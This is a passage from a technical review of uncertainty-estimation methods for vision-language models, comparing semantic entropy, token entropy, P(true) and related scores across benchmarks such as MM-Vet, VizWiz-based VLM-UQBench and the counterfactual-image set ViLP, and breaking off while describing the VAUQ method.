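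Counting has the same weakness. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) describes a model that counted four baseball players in a picture of three and gave the word "Four" a probability of 92 percent. According to the paper, repeated sampling should expose such errors because the answers will vary between three and four. At temperature 1, however, ten samples would all be "Four" 43 percent of the time, and every measure of spread would then be zero. A bias learned in training can have the same effect. On MeasureBench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B read 73 percent of the real clock photographs as 10:10.

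*Counting Circuits* (2026) probes a model's uncertainty about a count without sampling open answers. For every K from 0 to 100, the model answers yes or no to the statement that the image contains K objects. The range of numbers that get a yes directly measures numerical uncertainty, and it can show that a model that always gives 12 as its open answer would also answer yes to 15. But this takes 101 questions per image, about ten times as many runs as ordinary sampling.

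## Which measure picks out wrong answers best, and how answer length matters

Two studies from 2026 each compare uncertainty scores on about a dozen VLMs. Shi and colleagues tested scores that need only the text of the answers, including lexical similarity, NumSet and discrete semantic entropy. Seifi and colleagues compared semantic entropy with scores based on token probabilities, which take less computation. Neither study includes the sampling estimate of predictive entropy, so there is no single ranking of all the measures.

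### Three text-only scores on thirteen models

Shi and colleagues compared the scores on three benchmarks. LLaVA-Bench has 60 open-ended questions about everyday images, MM-Vet-V2 has questions that combine skills such as reading text and interpreting charts, and VQA-RAD has more than 3,500 questions about 315 radiology images. The comparison is fair because they computed every score from the same ten answers per question. But they generated those answers from blurred images and reworded questions at a temperature of 0.1, so the results may not hold for ten samples drawn at temperature 1 from one unaltered image and question.

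These are the AUROCs averaged over the 13 models:

| Score | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet-V2 | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| NumSet | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Discrete semantic entropy beat NumSet in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and benchmark. This makes sense, since NumSet ignores the sizes of the sets. The average gain was only about 0.03 on each benchmark. Shi and colleagues also measured the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a system rejects more of the uncertain ones. Semantic entropy beat NumSet on this measure in 30 of the 39 combinations.

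Lexical similarity was less consistent. On LLaVA-Bench, its AUROC was 0.77 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.70 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.70 and 0.58 for discrete semantic entropy. These leads come from only 60 questions. If a model gets half of them right, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.07.

On VQA-RAD, lexical similarity had an AUROC of 0.504, which is about chance, for two InternVL models, and it was barely above chance for two LLaVA-NeXT models. One likely reason is that medical answers often depend on a single word. For example, "There is a fracture" and "there is no fracture" have a ROUGE-L score of 0.75. Nearest-neighbour entropy, which Shi and colleagues also computed with ROUGE-L, did no better on these scans, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61.

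The eigenvalue score, the continuous version of NumSet, did much worse than it had on text. It beat NumSet in all twelve of Lin and colleagues' text-only combinations but lost to it in 35 of 39 here. For seven models on LLaVA-Bench its AUROC was below 0.5, so it tended to give right answers higher uncertainty than wrong ones. The models, answers and sampling all differed between the two studies, so images may not be the cause. Still, the way scores rank in text-only tests is weak evidence of how they will rank on VLMs.

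### Harmless variation and contradiction

Shi and colleagues object that discrete semantic entropy depends mostly on the number of sets and cannot tell harmless variation from contradiction. In their example, a group of compatible answers scores 1.522 and a group of contradictory answers only 0.971. Both figures match groups of five answers, with logarithms to base 2, which makes the unit the bit (1 bit is 0.69 nats). Sets of two, two and one give:

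−(0.4 × log₂ 0.4 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) = 0.529 + 0.529 + 0.464 = 1.522

Sets of three and two give:

−(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971

The objection is correct because the formula uses only the sizes of the sets. If the two groups exchanged their contents but kept their set sizes, the scores would stay the same.

Part of the problem comes from the grouping rule, though. In another of their examples, "cut apple" and "process fruit" differ harmlessly, while "cut apple" and "wash banana" conflict. As with "a red handbag" and "a red bag", "cut apple" entails "process fruit" but not the reverse, so a strict rule puts them in separate sets. The looser rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for short answers would merge them. Kernel language entropy would treat them as partly similar, but Shi and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Recognizing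 partial similarity may not be enough, since the eigenvalue score also does this and still rated the harmless case as more uncertain in their test.

Their own remedy uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of weighing evidence that allows some belief to remain uncommitted. For each answer, they compute its average similarity to the members of every set and rescale these averages into shares that sum to one. The entropy of the shares, divided by its maximum, is the uncommitted part, u. The rest is divided among the sets:

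belief in set k = (1 − u) × share of set k

The final score gives equal weight to two scores computed from these beliefs. Belief divergence, meant to measure ambiguity, adds up the distances between the average beliefs of each pair of sets. Belief conflict is meant to measure contradiction. For two answers from different sets, it multiplies the first answer's belief in one set by the second answer's belief in another, and sums the products over all pairs of different sets.

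However, the conflict formula does not test whether two answers contradict each other. Suppose ten answers split evenly into two sets of identical answers. If the similarity between the sets is 0.1, each answer has shares of 0.91 and 0.09, and the uncommitted belief u is 0.44. The beliefs are then 0.51 and 0.05, and the conflict is 0.51² + 0.05² = 0.26. If the similarity is 0.9, the shares are 0.53 and 0.47, nearly all belief is uncommitted, and both conflict and divergence are practically zero.

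This is a problem because the similarities come from embeddings, which often place opposites such as "left" and "right" close together. A model guessing between left and right could look almost certain, while "a bag" and "a phone" would count as a conflict even if the woman is holding both. Shi and colleagues adjust the embeddings using links between answers in the same set. This may push the sets apart, but the links don't indicate whether the sets contradict each other.

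The combined score beat discrete semantic entropy in 37 of 39 combinations, by an average of 0.023 on LLaVA-Bench, 0.012 on MM-Vet-V2 and 0.009 on VQA-RAD. The gain is consistent but small, and it may come simply from using graded similarities. On MM-Vet-V2, divergence alone often did better than conflict alone. The only evidence that the method separates ambiguity from contradiction is a few hand-built cases. A stronger test would need many real questions for which people had labelled the disagreements between answers as harmless or contradictory.

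### Twelve models and three answer lengths

Seifi and colleagues tested two generations each of InternVL and Qwen-VL, at three sizes per generation. They sorted their benchmarks by the length of the expected answer:

- The short group has two multiple-choice benchmarks, ScienceQA and MMMU, and MM-Vet, whose 218 questions call for a brief answer in the model's own words.
- The sentence group is a set of 200 questions that require a complete sentence.
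- The long group has LLaVA-Bench and a second run of MM-Vet, in which the prompt asks for a detailed and thorough answer.

Besides scores based on samples, the tests included P(true), in which the model is given the question and its own answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. The probabilities of "true" and "false" are rescaled to sum to one, and the uncertainty score is one minus the probability of "true".

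| Score | Model runs | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The AUROCs are averages, and the number of runs includes the one that produces the user's answer. Kernel language entropy has the highest average on short and long answers, and P(true) has the highest on sentences. Seifi and colleagues suggest that self-judgement, which P(true) relies on, suits sentences because each contains a single fact, whereas a long answer contains many.

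Kernel language entropy leads on short answers only because of MM-Vet, where it reached 0.81 against 0.74 for token entropy at temperature 1. Token entropy was slightly ahead on both multiple-choice benchmarks, with 0.79 against 0.78 on ScienceQA and 0.72 against 0.68 on MMMU.

Ordinary semantic entropy reached only 0.71 on MM-Vet, using the same samples and entailment judgements as kernel language entropy. Seifi and colleagues attribute the gap to partial credit, which can still rank questions when the samples scatter over many sets. Partial credit also softens the judge's mistakes, since a pair that the judge wrongly splits in one direction keeps half its link. But the two scores also differ in their use of probabilities. Their semantic entropy weights the sets by length-normalised probabilities, while kernel language entropy uses none. A discrete semantic entropy computed from the same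 samples would show how much of the gap comes from the weighting.

### What happens to the samples as answers get longer

Ten sampled answers to a multiple-choice question usually agree. Seifi and colleagues found an average of 1.42 semantic sets on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU, compared with 5.2 for the sentences, 5.4 on LLaVA-Bench and 5.5 for the long answers on MM-Vet. All ten samples must have agreed on at least 58 percent of ScienceQA questions, because any disagreement produces at least two sets. Semantic entropy is zero for all of those questions, so it cannot rank them.

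Token entropy can still separate some of them. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The 90 percent sampling cut-off removes the third option and raises the others to 0.895 and 0.105. Ten samples will all pick the first option 33 percent of the time, giving a semantic entropy of zero, but the token entropy is 0.34 nats whichever options are sampled.

A long answer, of a hundred or more tokens, nearly always has a point where the model could have chosen another word without changing the meaning, and the maximum token entropy may come from there. Averaging over all tokens, like length normalisation, dilutes doubt about the one word that matters.

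The two versions of MM-Vet show the effect of answer length most directly because they use the same questions and images. Accuracy was also nearly the same, at 55.4 percent for brief answers and 54.6 percent for long ones.

| Score on MM-Vet | Brief answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
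| P(true) | 0.63 | 0.73 |

With longer answers, semantic entropy overtook token entropy because token entropy fell almost to chance, not because semantic entropy improved. The number of sets hardly changed, at 5.6 for brief answers and 5.5 for long ones. So when answers fall into only one or two sets, the cause is multiple choice, where a model can only pick from a list, rather than brevity itself. P(true) improved by 0.10 with length, probably because a full answer gives the model more to judge than a single word.

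Seifi and colleagues also tested format separately by removing the options from ScienceQA and MMMU and asking for the answer itself. Accuracy fell from 65 to 36 percent. The AUROC of token entropy at temperature 1 rose from 0.76 to 0.79, that of semantic entropy from 0.74 to 0.80, and that of kernel language entropy from 0.73 to 0.81. The change in format therefore moved both semantic scores from just behind token entropy to just ahead of it, although Seifi and colleagues conclude that only length matters. Length did have the larger effect. There is little reason to draw ten samples for a multiple-choice question, but doing so may be worth the extra computation for a brief answer in the model's own words.

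The long-answer results warrant caution because many of the answers GPT-4o graded were unfinished. Seifi and colleagues stopped every answer after 170 tokens, and the Qwen3-VL models reached that limit on almost all long-answer prompts. Some answers may have lost credit because they were cut off before the conclusion.

### Measuring token entropy at a higher temperature

For short answers, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 increased the AUROC of maximum token entropy from 0.62 to 0.75. The run at temperature 1 served only to measure uncertainty, and the user still received the answer generated at 0.1.

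The low temperature does so badly because it removes nearly all the entropy. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, for an entropy of 0.67 nats. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 58 to 1, so the first option has a probability of 0.983. The 90 percent cut-off then removes the second option, and the entropy falls to zero. Only splits closer than about 55 to 45 leave any entropy.

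The cut-off also affects the scores at temperature 1, because Seifi and colleagues computed token entropy from the truncated distribution. The entropy is therefore zero whether an option has a probability of 0.91 or 0.999. For P(true) they used the raw probabilities, since the cut-offs would have forced many values to 0.5 or 1. Using raw probabilities might have improved token entropy too.

A second run at temperature 1 may not always be necessary. The model's raw scores from the first run also give the temperature-1 distribution at each position of the answer it has already written. For a multiple-choice answer of one token, a second run could add no information. Seifi and colleagues argue that the temperature-1 results can't be recovered from the first run, because one different token changes every distribution after it. This is true of a newly sampled answer, but their comparison does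 not include temperature-1 distributions calculated from the first run's scores.

The higher temperature helped less as answers got longer. The gain was 0.04 for sentences and 0.01 for long answers.

### Larger models are better at judging their own answers

Averaged over all benchmarks, the AUROC of P(true) rose from 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters to 0.71 at 7 to 8 billion and 0.75 at 26 to 72 billion. Kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75, and maximum token entropy at temperature 1 between 0.67 and 0.68. On long answers, the order of the scores changed with size:

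| AUROC on long answers | 2 billion parameters | 7 to 8 billion | 26 to 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| P(true) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Each column averages only four models. If the trend continues, self-judgement would be better for the much larger commercial models, but Seifi and colleagues tested none of them. P(true) also needs token probabilities, which many of those models don't provide. Asking for a confidence score in words is a poor substitute. In the same tests, models gave the maximum confidence in 81 percent of the responses that contained a readable score, and their stated scores had an average AUROC of 0.60.

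P(true) also takes less computation than the number of runs suggests. The model judges its answer in one pass over the question and answer, while sampling another long answer means generating up to 170 tokens one at a time. Semantic entropy needs ten more generated answers and up to 90 calls to the model that judges entailment. Park and colleagues timed several methods with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViLP, a dataset that pairs questions with both ordinary and unexpected images. Semantic entropy took 12.4 seconds per question, while asking the model for a confidence score took 1.8 seconds.

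Using fewer samples reduces computation, but the evidence on how many are needed is mixed. In the main tests by Seifi and colleagues, cutting the samples from ten to five lowered the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.71 to 0.68. On a smaller subset with Qwen models, the AUROC was 0.66, 0.67, 0.66 and 0.68 with 5, 10, 15 and 20 samples. Ta and colleagues found clearer gains from adding samples with their own method, which also alters the image, and most of the improvement came before 15 to 20 samples.

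Based on their results, Seifi and colleagues proposed choosing the score by answer length. Their rule uses maximum token entropy at temperature 1 for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. It matched kernel language entropy's average AUROC of 0.74 with two runs instead of eleven. The average rose to 0.79 when they added a third run, with a prompt that lets the model reply "unknown", and ranked every question that got this reply as most uncertain.

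The rule needs a test on new data because Seifi and colleagues derived it from the same benchmarks they evaluated it on. They also used up to 60 questions from each benchmark to put the scores on a common scale, and LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions. Even with the extra run, the rule's coverage is well below what a perfect ranking would allow.

### One model, one dataset, two results

The same measure can do much better in one paper than in another. Park and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.601 for semantic entropy on MM-Vet with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Ta and colleagues reported 0.716 for the same measure, benchmark and model.

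| | Park and colleagues | Ta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to be scored | most probable token at each step, up to 128 tokens | most probable token at each step |
| Samples for semantic entropy | number and temperature not given | ten at temperature 1 |
| Weight of each set | sum of answer probabilities | described as answer frequencies |
| Judge of sameness | not given | DeBERTa, with hierarchical clustering |
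| Correctness labels | GPT-5, majority of three verdicts | labelling method not given |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.601 | 0.716 |
| AUROC of VL-Uncertainty | 0.697 | 0.659 |
| AUROC of a single-answer score | 0.766 (perplexity) | 0.687 (average token entropy) |

VL-Uncertainty is related to semantic entropy but changes the image and the question between samples. It beat semantic entropy by almost 0.10 in the first paper and lost to it by almost 0.06 in the second. Perplexity, which ranks answers by their surprise per token, did much better than semantic entropy in the first paper, but its nearest equivalent in the second did slightly worse. Only the second paper's results give some reason to draw ten samples.

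The way the sets are weighted could explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues define the probability of a set as the sum of the probabilities of its answers, without correcting for length. Suppose two contradictory answers of 100 tokens have total surprises of 30 and 35 nats. The first is then e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the second, and after normalisation the semantic entropy is only 0.04 nats. With length-normalised probabilities it would be 0.69 nats, about the same as for an even split. With longer answers, the uncorrected semantic entropy can therefore be low even when the samples disagree.

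The model that judges whether answers mean the same thing may matter just as much. When Tong and colleagues improved the grouping of answers on text-only questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose by up to 0.173, more than the gap between these two papers. Sampling temperature could also explain the gap. Ta and colleagues found that their method worked best at temperatures of 0.8 to 1 and that lower temperatures suppressed the variation it relies on. If Park and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature, semantic entropy would have had less variation to measure.

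The correctness labels can also change the result, even if the uncertainty scores stay the same. The GPT-5 prompt that Park and colleagues used contains the expected answer and the model's answer but not the question. If the question is about what is on a table and the expected answer is "a cup", a judge might mark "a cup and a plate" wrong, although the question would make clear whether the extra item matters. AUROC is computed from pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so changing an answer's label changes every pair that includes it.

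Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. With 218 questions, an AUROC of around 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.04, and both papers used the same questions. But both papers propose a new method and include semantic entropy as a baseline, so neither group had much reason to tune it. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between scores from separate papers mean little. A comparison is far more reliable when every score uses the same reference answers and labels.

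## Whether sampling notices trouble with the image

A person who sends a photograph to a VLM wants to know whether the model read it correctly. The spread of ten sampled answers helps to show this only if an unclear or misread image spreads the model's probability over several answers, and sampling reveals that spread. If both are true, ten answers that agree are a sign that the model read the image correctly.

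A few samples can easily miss a modest spread in the answers, especially at a low temperature. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, ten samples all agree 35 percent of the time at that temperature and 65 percent of the time at 0.7. More samples or a higher temperature will reveal the spread, but neither helps if misreading the image caused no spread. A model that gives its mistake a probability of 0.999 will repeat it in all of 100 samples about 90 percent of the time.

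Misreading an image can make a model's repeated answers vary, but how often this happens differs greatly between visibly poor photographs and clear pictures that show something unexpected.

### Photographs taken by blind people

VizWiz is a collection of photographs that blind people took with a mobile app, along with the questions they asked about them. Ten people answered each question, and five annotators marked the reasons why those answers might disagree. For their benchmark VLM-UQBench, Wang and colleagues used these marks to sort the items into four groups:

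- Clean items have at most one annotator who blames the quality of the photograph, and no more than two who blame any one problem with the question.
- Image items have at least four annotators who blame the quality of the photograph, with the same limit on problems with the question.
- Text items have a usable photograph, but at least three annotators call the question invalid or subjective.
- Cross-modal items have five annotators who all call the question ambiguous, or who all agree that the answer is not in the picture.

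Three researchers then removed unclear cases, leaving 150 items in each group except the cross-modal one, which has 122. In 113 of those 122, the problem is an ambiguous question.

Each model answered once at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 0.7. AUROC here is the probability that an item from one of the three troubled groups gets a higher uncertainty score than a clean item. Unlike the AUROC in the earlier comparisons, it doesn't depend on whether the model's answer was right.

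| Model and score | Image | Text | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lexical similarity | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, lexical similarity | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Answers therefore tend to vary more when the photograph is poor. Across all nine models, the AUROC of semantic entropy for poor photographs ranged from 0.67 to 0.87. The margin of error on these figures is 0.04 to 0.07, so the small differences between semantic entropy and lexical similarity mean little. The differences also depend on the sampling software. When Wang and colleagues reran Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the software they used for the other models, the AUROC of lexical similarity fell to 0.79, 0.82 and 0.69, while that of semantic entropy barely changed.

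The ten extra runs may not have been necessary. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the surprise of the single zero-temperature answer scored 0.84, 0.88 and 0.82, about the same as semantic entropy.

A high score also doesn't show whether the problem is in the photograph or the question. On all nine models, semantic entropy detected bad questions at least as well as bad photographs. A phone app would therefore need some other way to decide whether to ask for a new picture or a clearer question.

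Detecting poor input is a different task from detecting wrong answers, because a model can recognise a drinks can in a blurred photograph or misread the label in a sharp one. It can also reply that the picture is too blurred to read, which may be the best answer.

P(true), the score in which a model judges its own answer, shows how much the two tasks can differ. Its AUROC for Gemma 4 12B on poor photographs was only 0.29, meaning that the model was usually more confident in its answers to poor photographs than to clean ones. But 71 percent of its answers to the poor photographs were refusals, and a model can be justifiably confident that a picture is too blurred to answer from. When Wang and colleagues added "Answer with a short phrase" to the prompt, which reduced refusals in the models they tested, the AUROC rose to 0.79.

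### Whether a higher score means a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues damaged images to connect poor input with wrong answers. They used 462 questions with known answers about CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects, with a data file that lists every object and its position. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 98.7 percent of the counting questions correctly on the original images, but a strong blur turned 49.3 percent of its counting answers from right to wrong.

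Two new metrics compare the scores before and after the damage. One, the uncertainty reflection rate, is the share of items whose score rises. Even without damage, some scores rise by chance because the samples differ. Wang and colleagues estimated this noise by splitting the ten answers to an unaltered input into halves and comparing them. The resulting rate was between 0.45 and 0.48, slightly below one half because ties don't count as rises.

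They then altered the images, the questions or the relation between the two, on CLEVR and two sets of ordinary photographs, and computed three text-only scores, including lexical similarity. For each combination of model, dataset and type of alteration, they compared how often the scores rose with the noise level. The rate was above the noise level in 117 of 168 combinations with altered images, 61 of 120 with altered questions and 16 of 40 with an altered relation between the two. Harmless edits, such as resaving the image as a JPEG or cropping its edges slightly, left the rate within 0.02 of the noise level, so the scores do not react to just any change.

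The poor result for cross-modal changes may be partly due to the test, because GPT-4o rewrote many of the questions to make them ambiguous and nobody checked whether the new versions were ambiguous. When Wang and colleagues instead edited CLEVR questions so that several objects definitely fitted the description, the reflection rate on two models rose by 0.28 more than after a harmless edit.

The hallucination consistency coefficient measures whether the score rises most for the answers that become wrong. It is the correlation between the rise in the score and a variable that is 1 if a right answer became wrong and 0 otherwise:

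coefficient = (mean rise for answers that became wrong − mean rise for the rest) ÷ standard deviation of all rises × √(share that became wrong × share that did not)

Suppose 20 of 100 answers become wrong. The scores of those 20 rise by 0.30 on average, the scores of the other 80 rise by 0.20, and the standard deviation is 0.40. The coefficient is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.10.

The link was weak, with a median coefficient of 0.14 across 1,902 settings. The coefficient was clearly positive in 693 settings and clearly negative in 115. Many of the rest had little chance of giving a clear result, because 597 of the 1,902 settings contained fewer than ten answers that became wrong.

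On damaged images, high semantic entropy is moderately good evidence of a wrong answer. Among questions that a model had answered correctly before the damage, semantic entropy computed from the damaged image alone had a median AUROC of 0.72 for picking out the answers that became wrong. The change in semantic entropy between the original and damaged images had a median AUROC of 0.61. A likely reason it did worse is that a change combines the sampling noise of two scores. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that current scores only weakly track the errors that damage causes is true of these changes, but a deployed system receives one image and computes one score.

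### Refusals and the length of the answer

Answer length explains some of the apparent success on poor photographs. For Gemma 4 12B, answer length in words separated poor photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much the sampling-based scores add beyond length. They compared only answers of identical length, then separately removed the trend that length predicts, and kept the lower of the two results.

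| Model | Refusals on poor photographs | Length alone | Semantic entropy | Best sampling-based score after controlling for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 71% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, repeat run | 27% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the scores do no better than chance after accounting for answer length, although the result rises to 0.66 if length is measured over the whole answer instead of its first 20 tokens. For InternVL3.5-8B, length carries no information about the photograph, and the scores perform just as well after accounting for it. The problem therefore varies by model and is worst where the model often refuses. On clean photographs, the five models in the table refused at most 3 percent of the time.

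Wang and colleagues scored only the first 20 tokens of each answer, and 95 percent of Gemma's answers on poor photographs reached that limit. The length of those answers, counted in words, mostly reflects how many words fit into 20 tokens. A refusal consists of common words, which usually take one token each, while a product name can take several. The word count may therefore be an indirect sign of a refusal.

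Even if a refusal expresses uncertainty, software can recognise it from one answer, without ten more. Sampling is more useful if it also helps with answers that are not refusals. Controlling for length is a reasonable but crude way to test this. Another is to ask the model for a short phrase, which reduced refusals on poor photographs from 27–71 percent to 11–43 percent across four models. With this prompt, the best score for Gemma 4 12B reached 0.88, compared with 0.82 from length alone.

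Refusals are also an exception to the premise that an unclear image makes the answers vary. Ten replies that a picture is too blurred belong to one semantic set, so discrete semantic entropy is zero even though the model could not read the image. This does little harm because the user can see from the answer that something is wrong. For bad questions, the best score stayed above 0.60 on all nine models after controlling for answer length, so length alone does not explain the variation in those answers.

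### Clear pictures that defy expectation

A sharp photograph of something unusual can mislead a model more than a blurred photograph. Language models learn from text that chickens have two legs and zebras have stripes, and a VLM inherits these associations from the language model inside it. Its language prior is its tendency to give the usual answer in text, whatever the image shows. Researchers test for this with counterfactual images, which contradict common knowledge.

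*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLP, a benchmark of 300 questions with three images each. One question asks for the tall animal with the longest neck. One of its images shows a giraffe, the expected answer, and the others show other animals given long necks, such as a camel. Another question is about a soccer ball, which is ring-shaped in one image. A sentence before each question points towards the expected answer, and the model has to reply with a single word.

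Their design rules concern conditional probabilities, as a person would judge them. Given only the question, the expected answer should be very likely and the counterfactual one very unlikely. Once the person sees the counterfactual image, these probabilities should reverse. People answered 98 percent of the counterfactual items correctly, while GPT-4o answered 66 percent correctly. Without any image, GPT-4o got 92 percent of the ordinary items right and none of the counterfactual ones, which confirms that the text alone leads to the expected answer.

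ViLP's questions push the model towards a mistake. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used neutral questions, such as how many legs an animal has. They added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, a third leg to birds and a fifth to dogs, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and optical illusions. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17 percent, and 76 percent of their answers matched common knowledge. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2 percent. Later models may do better, although Vo and colleagues found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4.

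Two further experiments indicate that the models detected the change, even though their answers did not reflect it. A simple classifier that Vo and colleagues trained on the output of VLMs' image encoders identified the number of legs with 95 percent accuracy. Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy from 17 to 38 percent, probably because the background helps a model recognise a familiar subject and leads it to give the usual answer. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

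The errors were also stable when Vo and colleagues repeated each experiment five times, with average accuracy varying by less than one percentage point. Individual answers could still have changed, because changes on different questions can cancel out in the average. But with 2 percent accuracy on animals, sampling more answers would rarely produce the right one.

### Why the wrong answer keeps coming back

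A simplified calculation shows when a language prior would suppress the spread of sampled answers. Suppose the question alone makes "giraffe" 99 times as likely as "camel", and the model treats the image as evidence that multiplies the odds in favour of "camel".

| Weight of the image in favour of "camel" | Probability of "giraffe" | Chance that ten samples all say "giraffe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignored) | 0.99 | 90% |
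| 10 | 0.91 | 38% |
| 99 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | practically 0% |

The answers split evenly only when the image and the expectation have about the same weight. The model repeats the wrong answer when the image counts for much less than the expectation, and mostly repeats the right one when it counts for much more. The samples agree equally in both cases, so their agreement shows that one influence was much stronger than the other, but not which one.

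Park and colleagues measured the effect in a pilot study with LLaVA-1.5-7B on ViLP. All four scores they tested were much worse at detecting errors on counterfactual images than on ordinary ones. Performance fell by 40.9 percent for average token entropy and by 26.0 percent for EigenScore, which measures how far apart several sampled answers lie in the model's internal representations. In a later breakdown, the AUROC of token entropy was 0.83 on ordinary images and 0.48 on counterfactual ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B it fell from 0.68 to 0.45, so wrong answers about counterfactual images tended to have slightly lower entropy than right ones.

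Results for semantic entropy on ViLP as a whole, with ordinary and counterfactual images together, vary between models:

| Model | AUROC, Park and colleagues | AUROC, Ta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.520 | 0.535 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.635 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.637 | – |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.642 | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | – | 0.660 |

Pairs of images should be this hard because a model that ignored the image would have the same distribution of answers for the giraffe and the camel. It would be right about one and wrong about the other. Any measure computed from the answers would give both the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

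However, ignoring the image does not fully explain Qwen2.5-VL's near-chance result. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B answered 51 percent of the counterfactual questions correctly and LLaVA-1.5-7B only 30 percent. If a strong language prior alone determined semantic entropy's performance, LLaVA rather than Qwen2.5-VL should have the lower AUROC. Qwen models may concentrate more of their probability on one short answer, whether or not it is correct.

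Results are more favourable on the benchmark of altered logos and animals, where Ta and colleagues report AUROCs for semantic entropy of 0.728 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.700 with Gemma 3. These figures seem to conflict with the idea that models repeat the expected answer, but they may not describe altered images. Ta and colleagues used 458 questions that they call the original split, and Vo and colleagues use "original" for unaltered pictures. Even if the images were altered, the benchmark mixes very different tasks. A score could do well by separating types of question that models often get right from types they nearly always get wrong, without separating right from wrong answers within a type.

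### Wrong answers with confident image tokens

Ta and colleagues looked inside the model for the reason why some errors produce no spread. They took the counterfactual ViLP questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered wrongly and estimated how confident its internal representation of each image was. From the model's last layer, they extracted the image vectors, one for each small region, and passed them through the part of the model that normally turns a vector into probabilities for the next word. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a distribution over words for every region. The average entropy of those distributions is the visual entropy:

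visual entropy = (1 / number of image vectors) × Σ entropy of the word distribution for each vector

They then compared the 20% of images with the lowest visual entropy to the 20% with the highest. Since all these answers were wrong, a good uncertainty score should be high in both groups. Semantic entropy was high only for the images with high visual entropy. For the images with low visual entropy, whose vectors gave confident word distributions, the model repeated its wrong answer. Adding slight noise to these images raised semantic entropy, which led Ta and colleagues to a method that samples from altered images.

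Ta and colleagues interpret the result to mean that confident image representations make the answers less varied. The comparison shows only that the two are correlated. Some pictures may look more familiar to the model, which would make both the image vectors and the answers more confident. Ta and colleagues also describe these images as visually ambiguous, but the people Luo and colleagues tested had almost no trouble with them. The pictures are clear but surprising, so a better photograph would not help.

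Visual entropy may also not measure how well a model perceives an image. VLM-UQBench includes the same quantity, taken from Dropout Decoding. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it separated poor photographs from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.81, so it does respond to image quality for that model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC was only 0.62. On cross-modal items it was 0.35, meaning the clean items usually had higher visual entropy. The results of the experiment on wrong answers may therefore not hold for other models.

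Despite these doubts about the cause, the experiment identifies errors where misreading the image does not make the answers vary much. Sampling is not at fault, because there is little variation for it to reveal. Drawing fifty answers instead of ten would mostly repeat the same mistake.

### Comparing entropy with and without the evidence

If a model would give the same answer without looking at the relevant part of the picture, its confidence probably comes from somewhere else. Park and colleagues built their method VAUQ, short for vision-aware uncertainty quantification, on this idea. It needs no further sampled answers and works in four steps:

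1. The model answers at zero temperature, and the software computes the average token entropy of the answer.
2. The software adds up how much attention the answer's tokens paid to each region of the image, using the middle and later layers of the model.
3. It hides the regions with the most attention, typically between 20 and 80 percent of the image, and computes the average token entropy of the same answer again.
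4. It combines the two entropies into one score.

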